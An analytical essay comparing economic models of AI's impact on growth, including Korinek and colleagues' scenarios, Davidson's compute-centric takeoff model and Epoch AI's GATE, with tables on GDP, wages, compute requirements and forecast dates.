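K is the capital stock and r is the yearly cost of renting a unit of capital, with changes in both measured relative to an economy without AI. With ε set at 3, a 1 percent rise in the rental cost increases the capital stock by about 3 percent. If capital arrives slowly, its price rises, firms get less output from the same AI, and more of the gain goes to the owners of capital instead of to wages.

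The three scenarios give these results for the start of 2030:

| Outcome | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock, above the path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Average wage, above the path without AI | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
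| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because of the additional capital. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues tested this by changing ε and keeping every other input the same:

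| GDP in 2030, above the path without AI | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | Unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial scenario | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Extreme scenario | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |

Capital supply matters far more when AI is more capable. It changes GDP by less than 4 percentage points in the substantial scenario and by 22 in the extreme one. It can also determine whether workers gain. With ε at 1, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher. How quickly wages adjust matters less for output. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 36.6 percent higher than without AI if wages are fully flexible and 29.2 percent higher if they are very rigid.

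### What compute does in the model

Compute growth does not determine AI capability in this model. The share of tasks AI can affect and the saving on each depend only on the date and the user's choices. More capital lets firms run more AI without making it more capable, and the model does not distinguish chips from warehouses or any other capital. Compute appears only in the argument for setting ε at 3, which Korinek and colleagues admit is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because automated cognitive work relies heavily on compute, which companies finance on a world market and install within a year or two.

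The model does include research. Research spending follows a fixed path as a share of GDP, so when AI raises GDP, it also raises research spending, and the new ideas make workers more productive. But physical tasks hold research back and ideas take decades to accumulate, so the extra research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Those ideas do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues write that any gains from AI improving itself are in effect "hard-coded" into the path for cost savings. In Tom Davidson's model, by contrast, spending on compute and research raises the share of tasks that AI can do.

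### Whether the economy could pay for the path

An assumed path can require more investment than the economy could plausibly supply. Without AI, the US capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. In the extreme scenario it is 56.3 percent larger by the start of 2030. The difference is worth nearly two years of GDP, or about $66 trillion at 2025 prices, and the economy would have to add almost all of it in three and a half years. To cover this as well as ordinary growth and the replacement of worn-out equipment, investment would have to average roughly three-quarters of GDP, compared with about a quarter without AI. It would still have to average more than half of GDP in the run with ε at 1, and more than a third in the substantial scenario.

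Korinek and colleagues reply that some of the capital could come from abroad, so they do not need to divide US output between consumption and investment. This is hard to believe for $66 trillion of capital. They acknowledge that the model leaves out households' saving decisions, and they plan to link the return on capital to economic growth in a later version, which they say could raise that return substantially. More expensive capital would move the extreme result closer to the results of the runs with less responsive supply. The 32.4 percent figure is probably too high for the AI it describes, but the modest scenario is unaffected because it needs hardly any unusual investment.

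The research side has the opposite problem. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which accompanies the model with an online tool, says the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such AI would presumably speed up other research too, yet in the model the effect on ideas is tiny. More than one of the economists who reviewed a draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Korinek and colleagues agree that their research effect is probably a lower bound, partly because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

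### Scenarios without probabilities

The GDP gains in the modest and extreme scenarios, 1.6 and 32.4 percent, differ by a factor of twenty, and Korinek and colleagues do not say which is more likely. This is a problem for anyone who needs a single figure, such as a finance ministry projecting tax revenue. Suppose the ministry gives the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The average gain is 6.7 percent, and almost half of it comes from the extreme scenario. If the ministry instead gives the extreme scenario 2 percent and the modest one 68 percent, the average falls to 4.2 percent. The reviewers also disagreed about the weights. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

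Modellers argue that scenarios are useful even without probabilities, and the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* recommends them for finding policies that hold up under many different conditions. A labour ministry, for example, can test whether its unemployment insurance could withstand 12 percent unemployment without knowing how likely that is. Korinek and colleagues also argue that the inputs are measurable, so new data will show which scenario is closest, perhaps within a year or two. This argument works well for adoption, which government surveys already track, but less well for capability, because we could measure what AI can do in 2027 and still not know what it will do in 2030.

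The researchers also ran a survey that partly fills the gap. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and how widely people would use it. The researchers ran the model on each complete set of answers. The median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, and the middle half of results lay between 3 and 19 percent. These results reflect the public's beliefs, not probabilities from people who study AI, and they depend heavily on how the question is asked. Cognitive workers' median answer to the task questions implied that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but the median was 27 percent when the survey asked about their own working hours. The lower figure would put the share of all tasks that AI can affect at about 17 percent, below the modest scenario.

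### If compute growth slows

If a shortage of chips or electricity halved the growth of training compute from 2027, a user of the model could lower the share of tasks AI can affect and the saving on each, but would have to guess by how much and how soon. A user who thinks compute drives most progress would make larger cuts than one who credits better algorithms, so the GDP result would mostly reflect the user's guess.

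The run with less responsive capital has the same limitation. New data centres are scarce and expensive in this run, yet AI still performs 30 percent of all work in 2030, with the same assumed saving on each instance. If scarce compute also slowed the development of AI, the share of work and the saving would both be lower, and the GDP gain would be smaller than 21.3 percent.

Economists who assume a path can still use evidence about compute when they choose it. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the limits on future training runs and extrapolated past trends before writing their four scenarios, and they could revise those scenarios if chip supplies tightened. Economists can then weigh compute against other evidence without relying on one disputed equation. Assuming a path works well enough for a question such as what would happen to wages if AI could do half of all tasks. It is little help to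 a government deciding whether to tax data centres or restrict chip exports, because those policies could change how capable AI becomes, and the model's user would have to know by how much before running it.

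## The case for deriving capability from compute

A compute-centric model links chip supply to AI capability, which a government weighing chip controls would need to know. Fewer chips mean less effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic progress), and the model calculates how many tasks AI can do with that amount in each year. Modellers who take this approach start from compute because they can measure it. They can count chips, look up their speed and price, and estimate how much calculation went into training a system, whereas capability has no agreed unit. Effective compute is also growing about 14-fold a year, or nearly 3,000-fold in three years.

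Past gains in capability, including every ability missing from Andrew Ng's 2016 table, came with growth in effective compute. On this view, a forecaster who holds capability fixed while effective compute grows 3,000-fold is predicting that the input behind earlier gains will stop mattering. That prediction could be right, but it needs an argument, and a model that leaves out compute can't represent one.

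Supporters of this approach also point to its track record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists early forecasters who compared computers with the brain. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted around 2000 that AI would match humans in the late 2020s, which seems far more plausible now than it did then. But the record is short, and Hans Moravec, who pioneered the method, predicted in 1988 that AI would match humans in 2010 and later moved the date to 2040.

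### Davidson's two thresholds

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Cognitive work covers anything a person could do remotely, plus the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and counts AI as able to do a task if firms would profit from the changes needed to use it and could make them within a year.

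Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train an AI that does all cognitive work, even with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms then reduce the physical compute needed. His best guess is 10^36 operations, about 300 billion times the largest training run at the time. The figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much calculation it would take to train something like a human brain. Davidson raised her estimates tenfold because Cotra was forecasting a less demanding milestone.

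Davidson guesses that training AI to do a fifth of cognitive work would take 10^32 operations, 10,000 times less than for all of it. His evidence for that gap is thin and conflicting. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guesses that crossing the gap would take two more jumps of that size, or about 90,000 times the compute. A comparison with brain sizes gives a much smaller gap. People with brains 10 percent larger score about five points higher on IQ tests, so by extrapolation a brain ten times larger would score about 120 points higher, enough in his view to get from a fifth of the work to all of it. Training such a system might take 10 to 100 times the compute. But if AI could learn the easier fifth from tasks lasting seconds and needed tasks lasting months for the rest, the gap would exceed 100,000-fold. He settles on 10,000-fold and considers anything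 from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible.

Between the two thresholds, the share of tasks AI can do rises with the effective compute in the largest training run. Three quantities multiply to give that compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × calculation per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Davidson assumes that the inputs to AI progress grow faster once investors notice what AI is worth, which happens when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. After that, developers triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run each year until the share reaches a limit, and world spending on AI chips doubles every three years. Spending on chip research grows by 17 percent a year and spending on algorithm research by 25 percent. He estimates the resulting progress from past data, in which each doubling of cumulative chip research produced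 about five doublings of calculation per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative algorithm research produced about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

### A worked example

On these assumptions, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years before AI helps with any of the research. A 10,000-fold gap is four factors of ten, so crossing it takes about eight years.

Now suppose AI does some of the research. If it does 20 percent of the work, the staff can put all their time into the other 80 percent and get through 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much. To keep the numbers round, let AI's share of the work rise by 20 percentage points with each factor of ten, and let all growth in effective compute speed up in proportion:

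| Effective compute | Share of research AI does at the start | Speed of progress | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 to 10^33 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 10^33 to 10^34 | 40% | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| 10^34 to 10^35 | 60% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10^35 to 10^36 | 80% | 5 | 0.4 |

The total is four years instead of eight, and the last factor of ten takes under five months. This example overstates the feedback by assuming that a larger research effort makes investors' budgets grow five times as fast, and understates it by ignoring that AI can do far more of a task than the people it replaced. Davidson's simulation includes both effects and also accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. In his best-guess run, AI's help cuts the crossing from about 12 years to 5.

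He then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges he thought reasonable. The median crossing took 2.9 years, and the middle 80 percent ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2043.

### What the model implies for output

Davidson's model also projects world output, which is why Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with it. In the median results, output doubles every 21 years, about the usual pace, when full automation is ten years away. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and about eight months in the final year.

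Until AI can do every task, the tasks it cannot do hold back growth. If AI takes over half of all tasks, output rises between twofold and eightfold, depending on how much AI is in use and how essential the remaining tasks are. Some tasks also need machinery. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise GDP about sixfold, but no further.

The growth figures in Davidson's model are too high, as he acknowledges, because firms in the model use AI as soon as it can do a task. The model tracks what AI could readily do, and he expects AI's actual impact to arrive more slowly, at least until AI is well beyond human ability. For an economist, the treatment of investment is another weakness. Nobody in the model decides whether a larger training run would be profitable. Budgets follow growth rates that Davidson chose, an approach he calls "hacky", whereas GATE makes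 investment a choice.

### Tasks ranked by compute

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) builds the idea that harder tasks need more compute into a standard growth model. It divides work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in the O*NET catalogue. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' expressions. It ranks these pieces by how many operations a machine needs for each, which can differ greatly from how hard people find them. A machine can multiply two numbers in one operation but needs a great many to walk over rough ground.

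An automation index marks the most demanding piece of work that machines can do at a given time:

I(t) = I₀ × e^(gt)

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computation they require and models automation as an index that moves up the ranking. The index grows at a constant rate, based on the steady growth of computing power. Capital or people can do any task below the index, but only people can do the tasks above it. The effect on the economy depends on how tasks are spread along the ranking. If some tasks always lie beyond the index, and it passes 1 percent of the remaining ones each year, output grows at about 2 percent a year, as it does now. But the brain's own computing capacity is finite, so there may be a hardest task, in which case automation is complete once the index passes it. The paper's two scenarios of full automation place that date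 20 and 5 years ahead, following a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

In the 20-year scenario, machines do about 61 percent of the work at the start, and their share rises by about two percentage points a year. Wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy settles into growth of 18 percent a year. That figure comes from a short formula. Once machines can do everything, output is proportional to the total of capital and labour, and labour soon becomes a negligible part of it. Growth then depends on how much households save:

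growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η

A, the output from one unit of capital in a year, is set at 0.5. The other terms are the rate at which people discount the future (ρ, 0.04), the rate at which capital wears out (δ, 0.1) and people's reluctance to let consumption vary over time (η, 2). The result is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2, or 0.18.

The formula includes neither the growth of compute nor the 20 years. The 5-year scenario leads to the same 18 percent sooner. If A were 0.3, close to the present ratio of output to capital in the United States, growth would be 8 percent. Korinek and Suh show in an extension that growth eventually stops if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. In their model, compute determines when fast growth arrives, and assumptions about capital and saving determine how fast it is.

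The index also rises at the same rate however much the economy invests in chips, so capability still follows an assumed path.

### From brains to benchmarks

Davidson's inputs are now out of date. For example, he assumed that the efficiency of training algorithms would double every two and a half years, but the estimate most researchers quote today is eight months. At the current growth rate of 14-fold a year, effective compute would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years, even with no help from AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating his model with newer data moves its median date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

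That document introduced a successor model from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The new model keeps effective compute and the feedback from AI research but drops the comparison with the brain. The group argued that, by 2025, AI's performance on tests was better evidence of how much compute a given ability requires.

The group chose the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time. The group extends the trend of time horizons against effective compute and judges what horizon an "automated coder" would need, meaning an AI so good that a leading developer would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The trend then gives the effective compute required, and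 the rest of the model estimates when developers will reach it. Later stages cover AI that chooses research directions as well as the best human researchers, and then AI that improves itself without humans.

The weak step is judging what horizon an automated coder needs. If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring one year instead of one month delays the automated coder by 14 months, and no test can show which requirement is right. By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

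In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow ever faster as compute increases, and that the answer greatly changes the predicted date. So they added two other ways of setting the requirement.

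Their preferred measure is coding speedup, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A speedup of 1 means no help, so they track the speedup minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 when an automated coder arrives. The speedup minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028. The full model adjusts for changes in the growth of compute and for AI's own contribution to research.

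Estimates of today's speedup vary widely. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, but people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a speedup of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and a speedup of 4 to about September 2027.

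The other addition is revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The modellers extend that relation to guess a company's revenue when it first has an automated coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute companies use to serve customers.

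All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share one projection of effective compute, so an error there would shift all three dates together. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges that its authors may have leaned unconsciously towards numbers that confirmed their views. Their medians still spanned more than two years, at November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

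### The November forecast

Three months later, those dates were outdated. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

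All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date is February 2027.

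Keeping only those runs is a reasonable response to the model's underestimate of the speedup, but it relies on the model being right about everything else. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the error that caused the underestimate and reached no firm conclusion. The group's earlier revision, in December 2025, had moved its model's date for a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mainly because the modellers changed how their equations represented AI's help with research. Less than a year after that revision, a new measurement led them to move their forecasts earlier by years.

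Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but disputes what follows for other work. People who expect slower progress usually think that AI will also need data from outside the field, which takes time to collect however good the AI researcher is. METR's evidence is about automating AI research and has no bearing on that claim. For an economic forecast, whether AI needs this data matters more than when the automated coder arrives, because software companies are a small part of GDP.

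The AI Futures Project doesn't forecast GDP, and its model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. Its forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. An economist could use the model to estimate when AI will gain certain abilities, but would need another model to estimate how investment responds to growth.

### A requirement nobody has measured

The main objection to all these models is that the compute requirement is a guess, uncertain by many factors of ten. Davidson finds that it matters more than any other input, followed by the gap between his thresholds. In a tenth of his 10,000 runs, AI can do all cognitive work before 2030, and in at least a tenth it cannot do so before 2100. An economist could say that guessing the compute requirement instead of guessing capability directly adds several steps to the model without adding any knowledge.

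Modellers answer that a large uncertainty in compute is a smaller one in years, because compute grows exponentially. Davidson tried three requirements, with a gap between thresholds to suit each:

| Compute needed for all cognitive tasks (2020 algorithms) | Gap from 20% of tasks | Date in Davidson's model | Date by Cotra's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000-fold | 2038 | 2043 |
| 10^36 | 10,000-fold | 2044 | 2050 |
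| 10^39 | 1,000,000-fold | 2050 | 2062 |

Raising the compute requirement for full automation a millionfold delays it by 12 years, compared with 19 years under Cotra's method, which leaves out the feedback from AI research. The delay is shorter with feedback because, even when full automation requires a lot of compute, AI that helps with research can require much less, and its help speeds up the remaining progress. For the same reason, if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between the two requirements brings the date forward.

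The arithmetic behind this answer is sound, but the answer depends on compute continuing to grow. A million-fold uncertainty amounts to about five years if effective compute grows 14-fold a year, but about twenty if it only doubles each year. Even 12 years is a long time in macroeconomics. For a finance ministry planning to 2045, it determines whether the most important event in the forecast happens within the planning period.

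Modellers also reply that every forecast involves a guess about future capability. An economist who forecasts to 2035 with today's capability is assuming that the compute available by then will not be enough to automate much more. This is true, but a ten-year forecast of small gains needs only that one assumption, while Davidson needs assumptions about two thresholds, a schedule between them, spending paths and the returns to research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the sceptics' worry that a string of individually plausible steps can produce an implausible whole. Five independent steps that are each 80 percent likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true. Supporters of detailed forecasts reply that stating the steps lets critics identify the one they reject. Davidson varies the inputs, which accounts for errors in the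 numbers but not for a step that is modelled the wrong way.

Replacing brain comparisons with measured trends has narrowed estimates for coding, where researchers can check forecasts against new data every few months. It has helped much less for the rest of the economy, because there is no comparable trend for nursing or running a warehouse. The AI Futures Project's August update also calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". Tadepalli points out that METR did not attribute much of the speedup at Anthropic to faster growth in training compute, though he thinks more compute for experiments probably contributed. If he is right, compute still drives progress, but a model with a single threshold for training compute will attribute that progress to the wrong use of compute.

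Davidson draws one conclusion that does not depend on an exact estimate of how much compute AI needs to do everything. He argues that three beliefs are hard to hold together: that AI will add tens of trillions of dollars a year to output well before it can do everything, that the compute requirement for doing everything is not extremely high, and that decades will separate these two milestones. Gains that large would attract investment and speed up research, which would raise compute to the required level within about ten years. An economist who expects both those gains and a slow transition has to believe either that the requirement is very high or that money and research will stop increasing compute by much.

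## GATE, a growth model that contains compute

*GATE*, a growth model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, is the fullest attempt so far to put compute inside a macroeconomic model. In it, AI budgets depend on how much the economy could gain from AI, and the economy depends on what AI can do. Davidson, by contrast, chose the growth of AI budgets himself, and the AI Futures Project leaves out the wider economy. Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term economists also use for models that combine the climate and the economy, and offers an online tool in which anyone can change the inputs.

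In the model, one imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, runs the world economy to make an average household as well off as possible over time. Every year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, chip research and algorithm research. The planner also divides the world's AI compute between training new systems and running existing ones. The model has no firms, prices, wages or interest rates.

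### From money to effective compute

The stock of effective compute, C, changes each year as follows:

change in C = (g − δ) × C + I × H × S

The first term covers chips already in use. Better algorithms raise what these chips can do at the rate g, while a share δ of the chips wears out. The second term covers new chips. I is the money spent on them, H is hardware price-performance, and S is the gain from algorithmic progress since 2025. Better algorithms therefore improve every chip, while better chip designs help only with new purchases. At the start of the default run g is 70 percent and δ is 30 percent, so existing compute becomes 40 percent more useful in a year without any purchases. Epoch AI set g well below the 2.83-fold yearly gain that researchers estimate for language models, because it expects slower progress towards automating every task than on particular benchmarks.

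Research improves both chips and algorithms. For chips:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

R is the year's research spending, φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as chips improve, λ measures how much extra spending helps, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to recent progress. Algorithms follow an equation of the same form. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Progress also slows as chips and algorithms approach their ceilings, which Epoch AI puts at 100,000 times the 2025 level for chips and 10,000 times for algorithms. The ceiling for algorithms is close to a guess, and Epoch AI's documentation gives a plausible range of a hundredfold to a trillionfold.

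The planner can also buy more chips, but buying them quickly costs extra, since a chip factory takes about two years to start production. With the default values, the cost relative to the normal price is:

cost multiple = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

Here x is the year's purchases as a share of the existing stock. Replacing the 30 percent of chips that wear out costs 2.3 times the normal price, and buying as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price. Economists usually use a power of 2 in this kind of formula for ordinary capital, but Epoch AI chose 4 based on its judgement of how hard the chip supply chain is to expand.

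### From effective compute to tasks

GATE ranks every task in the economy, physical as well as mental, from 0 to 1 by the training compute an AI system needs to do it. Epoch AI does not specify which real tasks come first. AI can do 10 percent of them at the start, a figure that Epoch AI chose partly to match the small share of world output that goes on compute. Above a lower threshold, the share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute:

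share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C_T − log C_low) / (log C_high − log C_low)

C_high, the compute required for every task, is 10^36.5 operations, a figure from the Cotra report that Davidson also used. C_low is about 10^30.6, so each tenfold increase between the two adds about 15 percentage points. C_T is the effective compute in the largest training run, with a bonus for using more compute to run the trained system. By default, running a system with 100,000 times the usual compute makes it as capable as one with about 300 times the training compute.

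Compute that does not go into training runs "digital workers". One digital worker is enough compute to match one person on a task for a year. At position i in the ranking, that takes 10^(15 + 9i) operations. The bottom of this scale comes from early software for recognising printed or written characters, at about a million operations per character and 20 characters a second. The top comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which Epoch AI raised about thirtyfold because the brain is so efficient. Everything in between is interpolation. The defaults together imply the following:

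| Share of tasks AI can do | Growth needed in the largest training run since 2025 (effective compute) | Cost of chips for one digital worker at the hardest of those tasks, at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 5,000-fold | $0.50 |
| 50% | 100,000-fold | $32 |
| 70% | 2-million-fold | $2,000 |
| 100% | 200-million-fold | $1 million |

When longer thinking first brings a task within reach, a digital worker costs up to 100,000 times the figure in the table. The cost falls to that figure as training catches up. If effective compute kept growing 14-fold a year, the largest training run would grow 200-million-fold in about seven years.

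### From tasks to output

Digital workers and people together make up the labour that combines with ordinary capital:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

L = (∫₀¹ Lᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Y is world output and K is ordinary capital. Lᵢ is the number of workers on task i, counting both people and digital workers on tasks AI can do, and only people on the rest. Because ρ is negative, too little work on some tasks holds back the whole economy. A is total factor productivity, which stays constant. In GATE, AI raises output only by adding labour, not by improving a factory's methods or discovering a drug.

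The planner maximises the household's well-being over time:

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which people discount the future (5 percent a year), n is population growth (0.25 percent), and η (1.45) sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. No formula solves this problem, so a computer starts from a guess at about 800 numbers, five decisions a year for 160 years, and adjusts them until it stops finding improvements.

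### One dollar round the loop

Suppose the planner spends a dollar on chips in 2025, which buys about 10^18 operations a year, or fewer if the planner invests quickly. Over the following year algorithms improve by 70 percent, so the chips still working do 1.7 times as much useful work.

The planner can use this compute for training or to run digital workers. Training adds nothing to output at first, because the largest training run has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do any task beyond the initial 10 percent. After that, more training lets AI do more tasks. Digital workers raise output directly. Once a system has enough training for a task a third of the way up the ranking, a dollar of chips can do one person's work on that task for a year. In the first year of the default run, 24 percent of output goes into AI. If the planner divides extra output in the same way, 24 cents of each additional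 dollar goes back into AI.

In GATE, AI progress feeds back into research only weakly, because AI does no research itself. It makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on research. In Davidson's model, AI takes over research work directly. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that AI in GATE could improve its own software explosively only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000 percent a year.

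### Growth in the default run

In the default run, world growth passes 20 percent a year when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho also report 12 percent growth when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, but that figure comes from a version with three added sources of caution. The launch post for *GATE* gives a wider range, 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent, because it covers the whole period of automation. According to the post, the world can afford enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades even on conservative assumptions.

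The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) tried the online tool for their podcast in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. When they narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens from 55 to 40 percent of the distance to full automation, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. When Benzell entered the highest compute requirement the tool accepts, 10^41 operations, growth still reached 10 percent a year by 2030. He and Fradkin put the chance of 20 percent growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and Benzell objected that such a model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. Users can cap the share of tasks that AI will ever do, but Epoch AI reports similar results up to a cap of 80 percent. A forecaster who expects ordinary growth to continue would learn little from changing GATE's inputs within the permitted ranges.

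### A $25 trillion budget

In GATE, the planner's optimal AI budget for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth as much.

Potlogea and Ho attribute the size of the budget to the value of automating all work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that value. Paying $25 trillion once would therefore make sense if it brought a gain of $50 trillion a year forward by six months. The planner also knows exactly how much compute is required, is certain that AI will eventually do every task, and counts every benefit to the world as its own. These assumptions make even very wasteful spending worthwhile. When the stock of chips is growing fast, buying twice as many chips in a year costs about 16 times as much under the model's cost formula, and the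 planner still buys them.

Real investors might hold back because they expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, do not know what robots will cost, or are slow to believe that the future will differ sharply from the past. Potlogea and Ho also accept that investors may see something the model gets wrong. On balance, they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, setting aside the harm AI might do. That evidence is weak because GATE leaves out robots, regulation and the time firms need to reorganise, each of which would lower the return on a dollar spent in 2025.

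### Adding caution

GATE's three optional sources of caution each weaken one of the planner's advantages. The first accounts for spillovers. A firm that invents a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit because its competitors learn from it, so firms spend less on research than a planner would. Potlogea and Ho set this reduction at a factor of ten, and the AI budget for 2025 barely changed, probably because the reduction applies to research and not to chip purchases.

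The next option makes investors uncertain. Potlogea and Ho assumed that investors saw AI as equally likely to stall once it could do 30 percent of tasks or to go on to do all of them. Together with the spillovers, this uncertainty cut the AI budget from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. But AI never stalls in the simulation, and investors learn this as soon as it passes 30 percent of tasks, so their doubt lowers investment only early on.

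The last option keeps workers from changing tasks, so anyone whose task AI takes over stops contributing, whereas the default run moves them instantly to the remaining tasks. With all three options, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, which is about the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30 percent around full automation.

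Potlogea and Ho were surprised that these changes had so little effect. They are wary of adding more obstacles, because a modeller who keeps adding them until the results look sensible has in effect chosen the results. That worry is fair, but it also applies to the defaults. Epoch AI chose to assume that AI eventually does every task, and none of the three options removes that assumption from this simulation.

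### What the reviewers thought

In a review that Epoch AI published, economist Ben Golub recommended the paper for a leading journal. He particularly praised its distinction between chips and algorithms, which he thought essential and had not seen in earlier economic models. He also liked that it includes physical limits and bottlenecks, which he said technology leaders often ignore.

His main criticism was that ρ never changes. An AI system that now makes experienced professionals more productive may later supervise or replace them, and he thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold after such a change. He also disliked treating digital workers as something an economy accumulates, since people start and stop them at will, and what accumulates is algorithms and specialised hardware. He asked for taxes and subsidies in the planner's problem, and noted that AI firms do not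 pay for the dangers they create, so it is not obvious that they do too little research. He wanted a better justification for the assumption that more training makes a task cheaper to run, because developers usually charge the most per unit of text for their largest models.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought it was better than earlier models at showing how money from automation pays for new chip factories. But he called some of its assumptions about research "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. The model also leaves out the compute that developers use for experiments, which he believed was more than they use for training or useful inference. Even GATE's fast scenario, set at the 95th percentile, was slower than the pace he considered most likely.

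Later evidence supports Greenblatt on research. With the default λ, the planner would have to spend about 44 times as much on research to get the 1.7-fold speedup that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI at one developer. A user can reduce this to 1.7 times by raising λ to 1, but AI in the model would still do none of the research.

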